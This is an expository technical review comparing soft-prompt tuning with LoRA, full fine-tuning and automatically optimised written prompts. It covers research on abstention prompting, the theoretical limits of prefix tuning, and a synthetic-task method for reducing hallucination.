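Belanec and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, but *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites several studies that compared it with LoRA. In 2023, Ning Ding and colleagues tested both on more than 100 tasks with T5 Base, and LoRA scored 1.96 points lower on average. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. A rank of 256 closed the gap for training on instructions, but not for continued training on large amounts of text.

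LoRA's performance also depends on which matrices it adapts. In another 2023 study on LLaMA 7B, LoRA matched full fine-tuning when it adapted every linear layer, but fell short when it adapted only two of the matrices in each attention operation. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* describes similar findings by Schulman and colleagues (2025) at Thinking Machines Lab, who showed that well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

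One exception is *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which tried to teach Qwen3-4B-Instruct to answer questions about industrial technical reports. LoRA made no significant difference, while full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 28.5% to 42%. The paper explains this by claiming that LoRA can adjust a model's behaviour but not its knowledge. That conclusion is too strong for one model and a handful of experiments, especially as other groups have matched full fine-tuning by configuring LoRA differently. Still, full fine-tuning is worth trying when a model has to learn a lot of unfamiliar material and LoRA has stopped improving results.

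### Choosing between the methods

LoRA is a safer choice than prompt tuning for most tasks because it is easier to train and usually performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls LoRA the standard method and lists prompt tuning as a niche method that is weaker on complex tasks.

Prompt tuning is most likely to perform comparably to full fine-tuning or LoRA when the model has around 10 billion parameters or more, the answers are short and there is time to search for a good learning rate. Gemma 3 12B, which Siddiqui and colleagues adapted, is about as large as the T5 model on which prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning. Their choice of method is therefore reasonable, although deciding when to answer "I don't know" is a different kind of task from those in SuperGLUE.

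It is less clear how many examples prompt tuning needs. Zhang and colleagues recommend prompt tuning or LoRA for a few thousand examples, LoRA for somewhat larger sets, and full fine-tuning for millions. In their experiments, prompt tuning tended to beat LoRA only on the smallest datasets. But *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which rates methods of adapting models, calls the evidence on small datasets mixed. It cites Li and Liang's finding that prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning with little data, and a 2022 study in which prompt tuning needed many labelled examples. Model size may explain some of this disagreement. The 11-billion-parameter T5 reached 99% on the SuperGLUE task that has only 250 training examples, but a smaller model might need many more.

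To help choose between a soft prompt and LoRA, Hugging Face suggests first trying a written prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples. If that works, a soft prompt may be enough. If it doesn't, Hugging Face recommends LoRA or a similar method, which can usually change the model's behaviour more than a prompt can.

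## Does it do better than a written instruction?

Soft prompts have usually done better than written instructions when researchers tried both on the same model, but researchers had put far less effort into most of those instructions than into the soft prompts. In the fairest recent comparison, which tested finding objects in images, the soft prompt did modestly better than the best automatically optimised text.

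A written instruction has practical advantages regardless of how well it scores. Anyone can read it, guess why it is failing and change a word. It also works through a text-only interface. A user can paste it into another model, whereas a soft prompt normally works only with the model it was trained on.

A soft prompt can learn from far more examples than a written prompt can hold. Worked examples in a written prompt take up context with every query, but a soft prompt stays the same length however many examples it is trained on. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors for a 20-billion-parameter model on 28,946 correct solutions to mathematics problems, far more text than fits into the model's context. The model's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 76.5% to 89.7%.

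### The 2021 comparison with GPT-3

Lester and colleagues compared their T5 results with published scores for GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE with few-shot prompting, in which the written prompt includes a few worked examples. A fully fine-tuned T5-XXL scored 89.3 with a sixteenth of the parameters, and prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning at that size. Even T5 Large with a soft prompt beat GPT-3, which is more than 220 times its size.

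This comparison shows that a trained prompt can make up for a much smaller model, but not that a soft prompt works better than a written one under the same conditions. T5 and GPT-3 differ in architecture and training data. GPT-3 was also given only a few examples of each task, while each soft prompt was trained on a whole training set, often thousands of examples.

Lester and colleagues tried the written prompts used with GPT-3 on T5, and T5 scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size. But those prompts suited GPT-3, and T5's shorter input may have put it at a disadvantage.

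A fair comparison would use the same frozen model and labelled data for both methods, and put effort into improving both prompts. For soft prompts, that includes choosing the starting values. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025), 32-vector prompts scored 50.8% on a set of hard reasoning tasks when training started from the embeddings of real tokens, but 34.4% when it started from random numbers.

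### Automatic search for better wording

Programs can now improve written prompts by having a language model revise them. A prominent example is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. It works as follows:

1. GEPA runs the model with the current prompt on a few training questions. It collects the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as the error message from a failed program.
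2. A language model reads all of this, identifies what in the prompt led to mistakes, and writes a new version.
3. GEPA tests the new version on the same questions. If the score rises, the new version joins a pool of candidates, and GEPA scores it on a separate validation set.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation question, favouring prompts that lead on many.

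Step 4 keeps the search from getting stuck on one early success. On four tasks, always revising the best prompt so far raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, an open model, by 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 points with GEPA's method.

Across six tasks, including mathematics and questions that require several documents, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning with LoRA on the same model reached only 48.9, despite using about six times as many trial runs. GEPA needs no gradients, so it also works on closed models, and it raised GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. Agrawal and colleagues compare GEPA with reinforcement learning and other text searches, not with soft prompts. But their results show how much an instruction can improve, so a soft prompt that beats an unoptimised instruction is only weak evidence that soft prompts do better than written ones.

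Some of these gains may come from formatting. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested GEPA on a DeepSeek model with 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, while manual improvements added only 2 points, which could be due to chance. GEPA's prompt included instructions to output only the final answer and to follow formatting rules, such as using exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into exact matches. A soft prompt can learn such conventions from its training answers, so a written prompt that omits them is at a disadvantage.

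The evidence is mixed on whether wording optimised for one model works on others. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, three quarters of the gain from optimising on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that hand-written prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning worked better than the optimised ones on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on GLM 5 for algebra. That paper's percentages all fit a test of 36 questions, so some of these differences may be only one or two answers.

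### Soft and written prompts on the same model

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) comes closest to a fair test. It adapts Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, to detect objects in 20 specialised fields such as aerial photography and industrial inspection. Each method had the same ten labelled images per field. The score is mean average precision, which measures how accurately the model identifies objects and draws boxes around them, on a scale from 0 to 100.

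| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Hand-written instructions | 11.3 |
| GEPA | 11.6 |
| DetPO, a text search designed for object detection | 12.5 |
| Soft prompt, 1 to 3 vectors | 14.2 |
| Best of six LoRA settings | 14.2 |

The soft prompt beat DetPO by 1.7 points and was much shorter, since the optimised text prompts ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens. On industrial images, however, DetPO scored 9.9 and the soft prompt 8.7.

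The lead is also uncertain because the scores come from single runs, and repeated runs of the soft prompt varied by 20% to 28%. In a separate test of vector position on nine of the fields, vectors between the image and the text averaged 12.4, while vectors at the very front, as in ordinary prompt tuning, averaged 9.6, barely above the unadapted model's 8.9. Ordinary prompt tuning might therefore not have beaten the text searches. On a second model, Gemma 4 12B, the soft prompt added less than a point on average and lowered scores on three of eight fields.

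Zhang, Yang and colleagues found a much larger gap on mathematics, but they compared their soft prompt only with hand-written instructions. They trained the soft prompt to make a model imitate a version of itself that had undergone further reinforcement learning. On 100 new questions, they measured the KL divergence between the prompted model's next-token probabilities and those of the further-trained version. The soft prompt removed 86.8% of the original divergence. An instruction to question and check each intermediate result removed 2.1%, and a longer version of that instruction removed 1.6%.

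This measure strongly favours the soft prompt, which was trained on the teacher's solutions and could pick up their phrasing. An instruction might help the model solve more problems but still score close to zero because the solutions are worded differently. Zhang, Yang and colleagues do not report how many problems the model solved with the written instructions, so it is unknown how large the practical advantage is.

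### What text prompts cannot do in theory

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits on text prompts, also called hard prompts. Finding the best text prompt of reasonable length for a given model and task is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, so no known method does it quickly in every case. GEPA can still find good prompts, and training a soft prompt does not guarantee the best result either.

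Another theorem shows that, for some sets of questions, no model with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers just by receiving different text prompts of limited length. Counting shows why this is plausible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, but about 10⁶⁰² ways to assign "yes" or "no" to 2,000 questions. Most of those assignments therefore have no 100-token prompt that produces them.

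Each vector in a soft prompt can hold far more information than a written token. A token chosen from the model's vocabulary carries about 17 bits, while a vector of 3,840 two-byte numbers can hold 61,440. Yu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a soft prompt can make a suitable model memorise any finite dataset. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) also found in small experiments that soft prefixes can change a network's internal values in ways that real tokens cannot.

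This extra capacity matters most when a task depends on many arbitrary details. Many useful tasks follow a rule that fits into a sentence.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a text prompt needs roughly as many training examples as it has tokens before its performance reliably carries over to new questions. If this applies to prompts found by automatic search, ten images were too few for the long text prompts in the object-detection test, which may partly explain why the searches improved performance so little there.

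### Asking a model to abstain

Abstention seems well suited to a written instruction, because it is easy to write "say 'I don't know' when you are unsure." Siddiqui and colleagues compared their soft prompt with a one-sentence instruction of this kind. But models differ greatly in how they respond to such wording.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a plain instruction like this against a more detailed prompt. Their I-CALM prompt has three parts:

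- It asks the model to state its confidence in its answer.
- It announces payoffs: +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know".
- It lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

The payoffs are only stated in the prompt, and the model is not trained. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This exceeds the 0.4 earned by abstaining only when p is above 0.7, so a model that maximised its payoff would answer only when it was more than 70% sure.

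The test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. When a model abstained, Zong and colleagues asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right or a wrong answer. They also tried a confidence threshold, where software keeps only the answers with the highest stated confidence, and set it so that it kept the same number of answers as I-CALM.

The table converts their results into outcomes per 100 questions. Rounding means that some rows do not add up to 100.

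| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| | Plain instruction | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| | Confidence threshold | 38 | 18 | 44 |
| | I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| | Plain instruction | 48 | 23 | 30 |
| | Confidence threshold | 47 | 23 | 29 |
| | I-CALM | 48 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 31 | 66 | 4 |
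| | Plain instruction | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| | Confidence threshold | 19 | 26 | 55 |
| | I-CALM | 22 | 23 | 55 |

The plain instruction worked well on Gemini, where it halved the number of wrong answers and removed 8 right ones. On GPT-5 mini it also removed half of the right answers, and it made Llama decline almost every question. I-CALM made Llama usable again, but it was hardly better than the plain instruction on Gemini and slightly worse than the confidence threshold on GPT-5 mini.

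All three parts of I-CALM (the request for confidence, the payoffs and the principles) contributed on GPT-5 mini. With all three, the model answered 56% of questions. Without the request for confidence, it answered 25%. It answered 76% without the payoffs and 68% without the principles, and in both cases more of its answers were wrong.

However, the announced payoffs do not precisely control when a model answers. In a separate test on GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. A model that maximised its payoff would then answer only when it was more than 99% sure. But GPT-5 mini withheld 47% of its wrong answers, almost the same share as before (48%). Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased this share to 78%, although a payoff-maximising model would never answer at that reward.

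Zong and colleagues did not test soft prompts, so their results do not show whether training one would make a model better than I-CALM does at declining the right questions.

### When an "Unknown" option backfires

Merely offering a way to abstain can make a model decline questions it could answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,000 logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, on average the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two datasets.

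Ling and colleagues then removed the option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Assuming they guessed whenever they could not solve a problem, they could solve only about a third of these. Overall accuracy without the option was about 79%, so these questions were harder than average. Many of the abstentions were therefore reasonable, but a substantial minority were not.

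Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. That is a sensible way to interpret a meaningless third option in a true-or-false problem, but the result shows that the presence of the option affected the models' answers more than its wording did.

The effect was small on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time. In tests on four sizes of Gemma 4, it was also much weaker in the larger instruction-trained models. Anyone who adds permission to abstain to a prompt should therefore test it on the intended model and type of question, and ask for a best guess after each refusal to see how many correct answers are lost.

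## What can a soft prompt change in a frozen model, and what can it not?

In experiments on small networks, training only a prompt or prefix could get the network to perform a task it had already learned, but usually could not teach it a task that required new operations. The mathematical argument for this limit holds exactly for a single attention layer, but is much weaker for large language models, which have dozens of layers.

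### The effect on one attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive the limit from the formula for attention. Here z is the score for how well one position's query matches another's key, w is the weight that softmax computes from it, v is the value vector and o is the output:

wⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]

o = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

Now place one trained vector in front, with score z₀ and value v₀. The ordinary tokens, or content positions, keep their queries and keys, so their scores stay the same. The only change to their weights is an extra exp(z₀) in the denominator. If the trained vector receives a share a of the attention, the new weights and output are:

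w′ⱼ = (1 − a) · wⱼ

o′ = a · v₀ + (1 − a) · o

The trained vector shrinks the attention weights of all content tokens by the same factor, so the ratios between them do not change. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the trained vector takes half of the attention. Their weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2, so the first token still has one and a half times the weight of the second. The output can change even though this ratio does not. If the tokens' values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the output without the trained vector is (0.6, 0.4). With a trained value of (0, 2), it becomes 0.5 × (0, 2) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.4) = (0.3, 1.2). Full fine-tuning could give the second token more weight than the first, because it can change the parameters that produce the queries and keys.

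The trained value v₀ is the same for every question, but the share a depends on the query, so a soft prompt can push harder on some questions than on others. A prompt with several vectors can also push in several directions. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) points out that attention runs as several parallel heads, each with short vectors, and concludes that a prefix can change a head's output in any direction if it has at least as many positions as the head's vectors have dimensions.

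In practice, trained prefixes seem to use little of this freedom. Petrov and colleagues found that the model divided its attention among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for different inputs. They suspect this is because each vector must both attract attention and set the direction of the push, and these two requirements conflict.

The share a also depends on input length, as *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) explains. If all positions had equal scores, 40 trained vectors would receive 80% of the attention when placed before a ten-token question, but only 2% before a 2,000-token document. Training can partly offset this by raising the vectors' scores.

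A very large share causes a different problem by making the output almost the same whatever the question. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for written prompts much longer than the task. With high probability, the model gives the same answer to all queries that have the same length and last token. This may also be why some of the soft prompts that Belanec and colleagues trained produced the same label every time.

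The share can't be exactly zero either, since exp(z₀) is always positive. So a prefix, unlike LoRA, normally has no setting that leaves the model unchanged. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a formal difference between the two methods.

### Why later layers can behave differently

The ratios stay fixed only if the content's queries and keys stay fixed. They do in the first layer, where the content vectors come straight from the embedding table. But the trained vector changes the first layer's outputs, so the queries and keys that the second layer computes from those outputs change too.

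In the following invented example, a trained vector with value (0, 3) receives half of the attention at every position in the first layer. The second layer's score for two positions is the product of their vectors' first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. The last column shows how the last position divides its attention between the two tokens, excluding attention on the trained vector.

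| | First token | Second token | Last position | Second-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without trained vector | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| With trained vector | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.38 and 0.62 |

The second layer now favours the other token, although nothing in its weights has changed.

Petrov and colleagues show that this influence has limits too. In a simplified two-layer network, each term that the prefix adds to the second layer's attention scores depends on the content of at most one position. A prefix might therefore make the layer attend more to numbers in general. Unlike full fine-tuning, it can't add a new rule for comparing pairs of tokens, such as making each number attend to other copies of itself. Their calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately between attention operations and make the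 real effects more complicated.

*PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that prefixes greatly change attention in language models, and that longer prefixes change it more. This is compatible with the derivation, because the prefix changes the overall pattern by taking a share of the attention, and ratios can change from the second layer on. But the prefixes still performed badly, so the paper argues that fixed attention patterns are not the reason for prefix tuning's weak results.

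### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Eliciting an ability means getting a model to use operations that its weights already carry out, while teaching one means adding operations that they lack. Petrov and colleagues tested this difference on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, using short sequences of digits. They trained each network on one or more tasks, then froze it and trained a prefix for a different task.

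| What the network had learned | Task for the prefix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% |
| Four tasks: sorting in either order, adding one, adding two | Sorting in descending order | 90% |
| The same four tasks | Sorting in ascending order, then adding one | 93% |
| The same four tasks | Replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs | 1% |

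A prefix could not make a network that had only learned to sort in ascending order sort in descending order, though full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy. Another network, trained on four tasks, had already learned to sort in descending order. Without a prefix, it got each task right about a quarter of the time, because only the prefix indicated which task to do.

The third result shows that a prefix can also combine abilities. But a prefix failed to learn counting, because counting requires finding other copies of the same digit, which none of the four tasks involved. The number of trained parameters can't explain this failure. In a four-layer network with the same earlier training, LoRA learned to count with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

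These networks are tiny, and Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may not apply in the same way to large models. In their 2023 abstract, they wrote that prompts and prefixes "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns". In a later version, which Genewein and colleagues quote, they changed "cannot" to "may not be able to".

A language model has learned so much that it is often hard to tell whether an ability is new to it. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) therefore proposes measuring how accessible a behaviour already was by the number of vectors needed to produce it, with fewer vectors meaning more accessible. In tests on Pythia, a family of small open language models, four vectors were enough to make the models repeat a single token almost perfectly. Chess was much less accessible. On a model with 160 million parameters, the loss for predicting moves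 fell from 2.40 without a soft prompt to 1.41 with 4 vectors and 0.92 with 512, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves.

The chess result also shows that a falling loss can be misleading. Nordby suspects that the soft prompts mostly improved superficial features, such as the format of the moves. However, he lacked the computing power to finish training most of his prompts, so his counts are rough.

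A prefix can also learn something from its own training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained prefixes to reveal what GPT-2 had learned about language, and repeated the test on a copy with random weights. The random copy scored well above chance, apparently because the prefix had learned which label was most common. An improvement alone is therefore weak evidence that the model already had the ability.

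### Two theorems that seem to conflict

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that soft prompts can do almost anything but can also fail on two training examples.

Their universality theorem covers functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another and do not change too abruptly. For any permitted error, there is a single transformer that can approximate every such function, given the right soft prompt. The proof works as follows:

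1. Round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions.
2. Assign a different soft prompt to each function, like a catalogue number.
3. Build a transformer that looks up the function from the soft prompt and applies it to the input.

The numbers become impractically large even for very small inputs. For example, if each sequence has two vectors of two numbers, between 0 and 1 and rounded to tenths, there are 10,000 possible inputs, each with 10,000 possible outputs. That makes 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions. Giving each function its own soft prompt requires prompts of 20,000 vectors, as many as it would take to write out the output for every input. By the layer count in the proof, the transformer could need a number of layers more than 40,000 digits long.

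Petrov and colleagues similarly show that a single trained vector can specify any table that assigns one output token to each input token, again in a transformer with weights designed for this purpose. In ordinary models, a vector can still produce some outputs that no single token produces. When they tried each of the 32,000 tokens of LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023, as the prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. When they varied one trained vector instead, they found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens, without searching exhaustively.

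In their second theorem, Wang and colleagues consider a one-layer transformer with fixed weights. Under mild assumptions about those weights, they construct a pair of training examples that no soft prompt, however long, can make the transformer reproduce. Both examples end in the same token, which has the same query in each, so its attention to the soft prompt yields the same average value v.

To simplify, suppose the layer's outputs for the two examples are the single numbers 1 and −1, and the desired outputs are 2 and −2. The soft prompt moves both outputs towards the same value, v. To move 1 to 2, v must be above 2, but to move −1 to −2, it must be below −2, so no v works for both. Adding more vectors to the prompt only changes how it produces v. Doubling the weights that produce the attention values would give both desired outputs.

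Wang and colleagues confirmed this on three small datasets built this way. Lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, whereas LoRA and full training of the feed-forward weights each brought it almost to zero.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. The universality theorem assumes a transformer that is as deep as necessary, with weights designed to look up functions, and its outputs can have a small error. The other theorem assumes a single layer whose weights are fixed in advance, and it requires exact outputs. A trained language model has many layers, but nobody designed its weights to look up functions.

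For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues prove a limit only under the strong condition that no layer's attention or feed-forward part can amplify small differences in its input. Under that condition, two different inputs never produce identical output vectors. This limit matters less for classification, because two reviews can receive the same label without producing identical vectors. Neither theorem therefore establishes what a soft prompt can do in a model like Gemma.

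### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues start from the training data instead of the attention formula. Suppose a network learns to predict sequences from many different sources. To predict well, it has to take into account which source probably produced the sequence so far. With enough training, its predictions should approach those of Bayes' rule:

P(source | sequence so far) ∝ P(sequence so far | source) · P(source)

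The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A prompt adds to the sequence so far, so it acts as evidence about the source. It can select a task by making one source seem almost certain, but it can't raise the probability of a source whose probability started at zero.

The researchers tested this account with coin flips. They trained a small transformer on sequences of 100 flips, each from a different coin whose probability of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads in n flips of such a coin, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The researchers then froze the network and trained soft prompts of six vectors for two new cases, one in which the coin always had a 0.2 probability of heads, and another in which each sequence came from a coin with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, chosen at random.

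The table gives the best possible prediction for another head in each situation, calculated from Bayes' rule.

| Flips so far | Random coins | Always 0.2 | Either 0.2 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 6 heads, 4 tails | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 10 heads | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A long enough written prompt could make the model predict the single coin accurately. After 200 heads in 1,000 flips, the prediction is 0.2006, and a few more flips hardly change it. Six flips are too few, because the prediction is 0.25 with one head and 0.125 with none. The soft prompt of six vectors matched the best possible predictor, but even the best sequence of six real flips did not.

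No prompt of real flips can make the network's predictions match a mixture of two coins, one with a 0.2 probability of heads and the other with 0.8, even though each coin was in the training data. The predictions would have to rule out every probability between those two. But if all probabilities of heads were equally likely at the start, any sequence of flips leaves a distribution with a single peak. For example, three heads and three tails put that peak at 0.5, which is neither coin's probability of heads.

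This argument might not apply to soft prompts, since their vectors don't correspond to flips. In the experiment, soft prompts improved predictions for the mixture, but the predictions remained clearly worse than the best predictor's, even when the prompts were lengthened to 25 vectors. LoRA and full fine-tuning both matched the best predictor.

The result depends on the training data. If a network had only ever seen coins that land heads with probability one third or two thirds, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave the two coins equally likely. Language models learn from text by many authors on many subjects, so it is hard to say which tasks or mixtures of tasks their training covers.

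One experiment by Genewein and colleagues also conflicts with a strict reading of the theory. They trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights, which had learned no earlier tasks for a prompt to select. The prompted transformer still came close to the best predictor for random coins and for the mixture, although its predictions quickly got worse beyond 50 flips, the length used to train the prompts. Perhaps random attention weights already provide a rough count of how many flips landed heads, which the soft prompt can use. Whatever the mechanism, a soft prompt can sometimes use operations that the model did not learn in earlier training.

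### What this implies for reliability

These results suggest that a soft prompt would bring out knowledge or caution that a model already has more easily than it would supply what the model lacks. This is an inference, because none of these experiments measured hallucination or abstention, and most used very small networks.

If a model already gives "Canberra" almost as high a probability as "Sydney", a soft prompt may need to shift the probabilities only slightly for the model to name Australia's capital correctly. But a soft prompt that only encourages accuracy in general can't supply a stranger's birthday that the model has never encountered. A soft prompt can also add information by storing some facts from its own training data, and researchers have even trained prefixes that store a long document. The stored facts help only with questions that they answer.

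A soft prompt can also make a model more cautious, because a model can abstain without knowing the answer. If a soft prompt multiplied the odds of "I don't know" by five on every question, a 33% probability of abstaining would rise to 71%, but a 2% probability would rise to only 9%. This reduces errors efficiently if the model was already more inclined to abstain on questions it would get wrong. Otherwise, it removes right and wrong answers alike. A real soft prompt can raise the odds more on some questions than on others, but only if the model's internal values distinguish those questions.

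Two findings would count against this inference. The first would be that soft prompts can teach a model invented facts with as few vectors and examples as they need to bring out facts it already knows, and that the model can then answer reworded questions about the new facts and combine them with others. The second would be that a soft prompt can make a model abstain mainly on questions it would otherwise get wrong, even though nothing in the original model's internal values separated them from the ones it would get right. The test questions would have to cover new topics, since the soft prompt might otherwise have learned only which topics usually came with "I don't know" in its training data.

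## Can a soft prompt make a model invent less?

In a 2023 study, a soft prompt made one language model invent noticeably less when it wrote clinical reports from supplied conversations, but it helped a similar model much less. In a better-known 2022 medical experiment, a soft prompt made a model's answers more complete and apparently safer, but clinicians found incorrect content in at least as many answers as before.

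### Practising on lists of names

Training a model not to invent things is difficult because checking its outputs is slow and expensive. If a meeting summary contained the made-up term "fixed liability response", for example, a simple program would not flag it, so people or a second model would have to check every output during training. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) therefore trained on an artificial task where a program can spot inventions instantly, hoping that the effect would carry over to real tasks. They call this method SynTra, for "synthetic transfer".

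In the artificial task, the model gets 100 random names and must list the first five that start with a certain letter, in the order they appear. Any name in the output that is not on the list is invented. Each list has exactly one correct answer, so ordinary cross-entropy can serve as the training loss.

The task also had to be one where models often invent things. Jones and colleagues used two models with 13 billion parameters, Orca and Vicuna 1.1, both derived from Meta's Llama. Before training, both gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of their outputs contained only names from the list. The models also did badly at reversing the words of a sentence and interleaving two sentences, but these tasks were less suitable because the mistakes did not look like inventions. For instance, the models often just joined the two sentences end to end instead of interleaving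 them.

The training worked as follows:

1. The input begins with a system message, a general instruction that comes before the user's request. It tells the model to be "helpful, honest, and conservative" and to use only the provided context.
2. Ten trainable vectors follow the system message. They contain 51,200 numbers in total and start as copies of the embedding for a space.
3. Half of the 100,000 training examples are lists of names, for which the loss is the cross-entropy of the correct answer.
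4. The other half are reference prompts, which ask questions about short passages. For these, the loss is a KL penalty, measured against the model without the vectors.
5. The full loss is α · CE + (1 − α) · KL, with α set to 0.5.

Jones and colleagues describe their method as an adaptation of prefix tuning, but it is prompt tuning because the vectors enter only at the input layer. They also fully fine-tuned both models on the same data for comparison.

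They then used each model's ten vectors, without further training, on three realistic tasks:

- answering 1,000 questions from users of the Bing search engine, each with ten retrieved passages
- answering 852 questions about meeting transcripts, such as what the group discussed about the budget
- turning 207 conversations between doctors and patients into clinical reports with four sections

In all three tasks, a hallucination is anything the supplied text does not support. GPT-4 checked each output for unsupported statements and scored it from 0 to 10, and any output that scored below 10 counted as a hallucination. An output with one unsupported detail therefore counts the same as one that is entirely made up.

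The original models received the same written system message, so any improvement from the soft prompt is beyond what that message achieves alone. However, the message was a single hand-written sentence whose wording was not optimized.

### Results for Orca and Vicuna

The table shows the percentage of outputs with a hallucination. "Names" means training on the lists alone, and "names + reference" means the full method.

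| Model | Training | Search answers | Meeting summaries | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | None | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| | Soft prompt, names | 9.9 | 16.2 | 44.8 | 23.6 |
| | Soft prompt, names + reference | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| | Full fine-tuning, names | 23.7 | 24.8 | 45.4 | 31.3 |
| | Full fine-tuning, names + reference | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
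| Vicuna | None | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| | Soft prompt, names | 26.2 | 35.7 | 83.1 | 48.3 |
| | Soft prompt, names + reference | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| | Full fine-tuning, names | 51.3 | 56.9 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| | Full fine-tuning, names + reference | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

With the full method, Orca's average hallucination rate fell from 25.8% to 18.3%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 31.5%. Most of the soft prompt's reduction came from clinical reports, where the rate fell by 18.4 points, compared with 1.7 points for search answers and 2.3 for meeting summaries.

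The average exaggerates the overall effect because it gives 207 clinical reports as much weight as 1,000 search answers. If every output counts equally, Orca's rate falls from 18.1% to 14.5%, and Vicuna's only from 30.8% to 30.0%.

Orca's improvement on clinical reports is also the only one from the full method that is clearly too large to be due to chance. Its hallucination rate there fell by 18.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Its fall of 1.7 points on search answers could easily be chance, since the standard error is about 1 point. Jones and colleagues write that optimising the system message "consistently reduces hallucination", but Vicuna's rate on meeting summaries rose from 31.4% to 33.3%, a change that is also small enough to be chance.

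Vicuna may have done worse because Jones and colleagues chose the settings on Orca. They tried two learning rates and three prompt lengths on separate search questions, then reused the best settings for Vicuna. They also suggest that Orca, which already hallucinated less, might be better at following an optimised instruction. The choice of settings seems at least as likely an explanation, since soft prompts are so sensitive to the learning rate.

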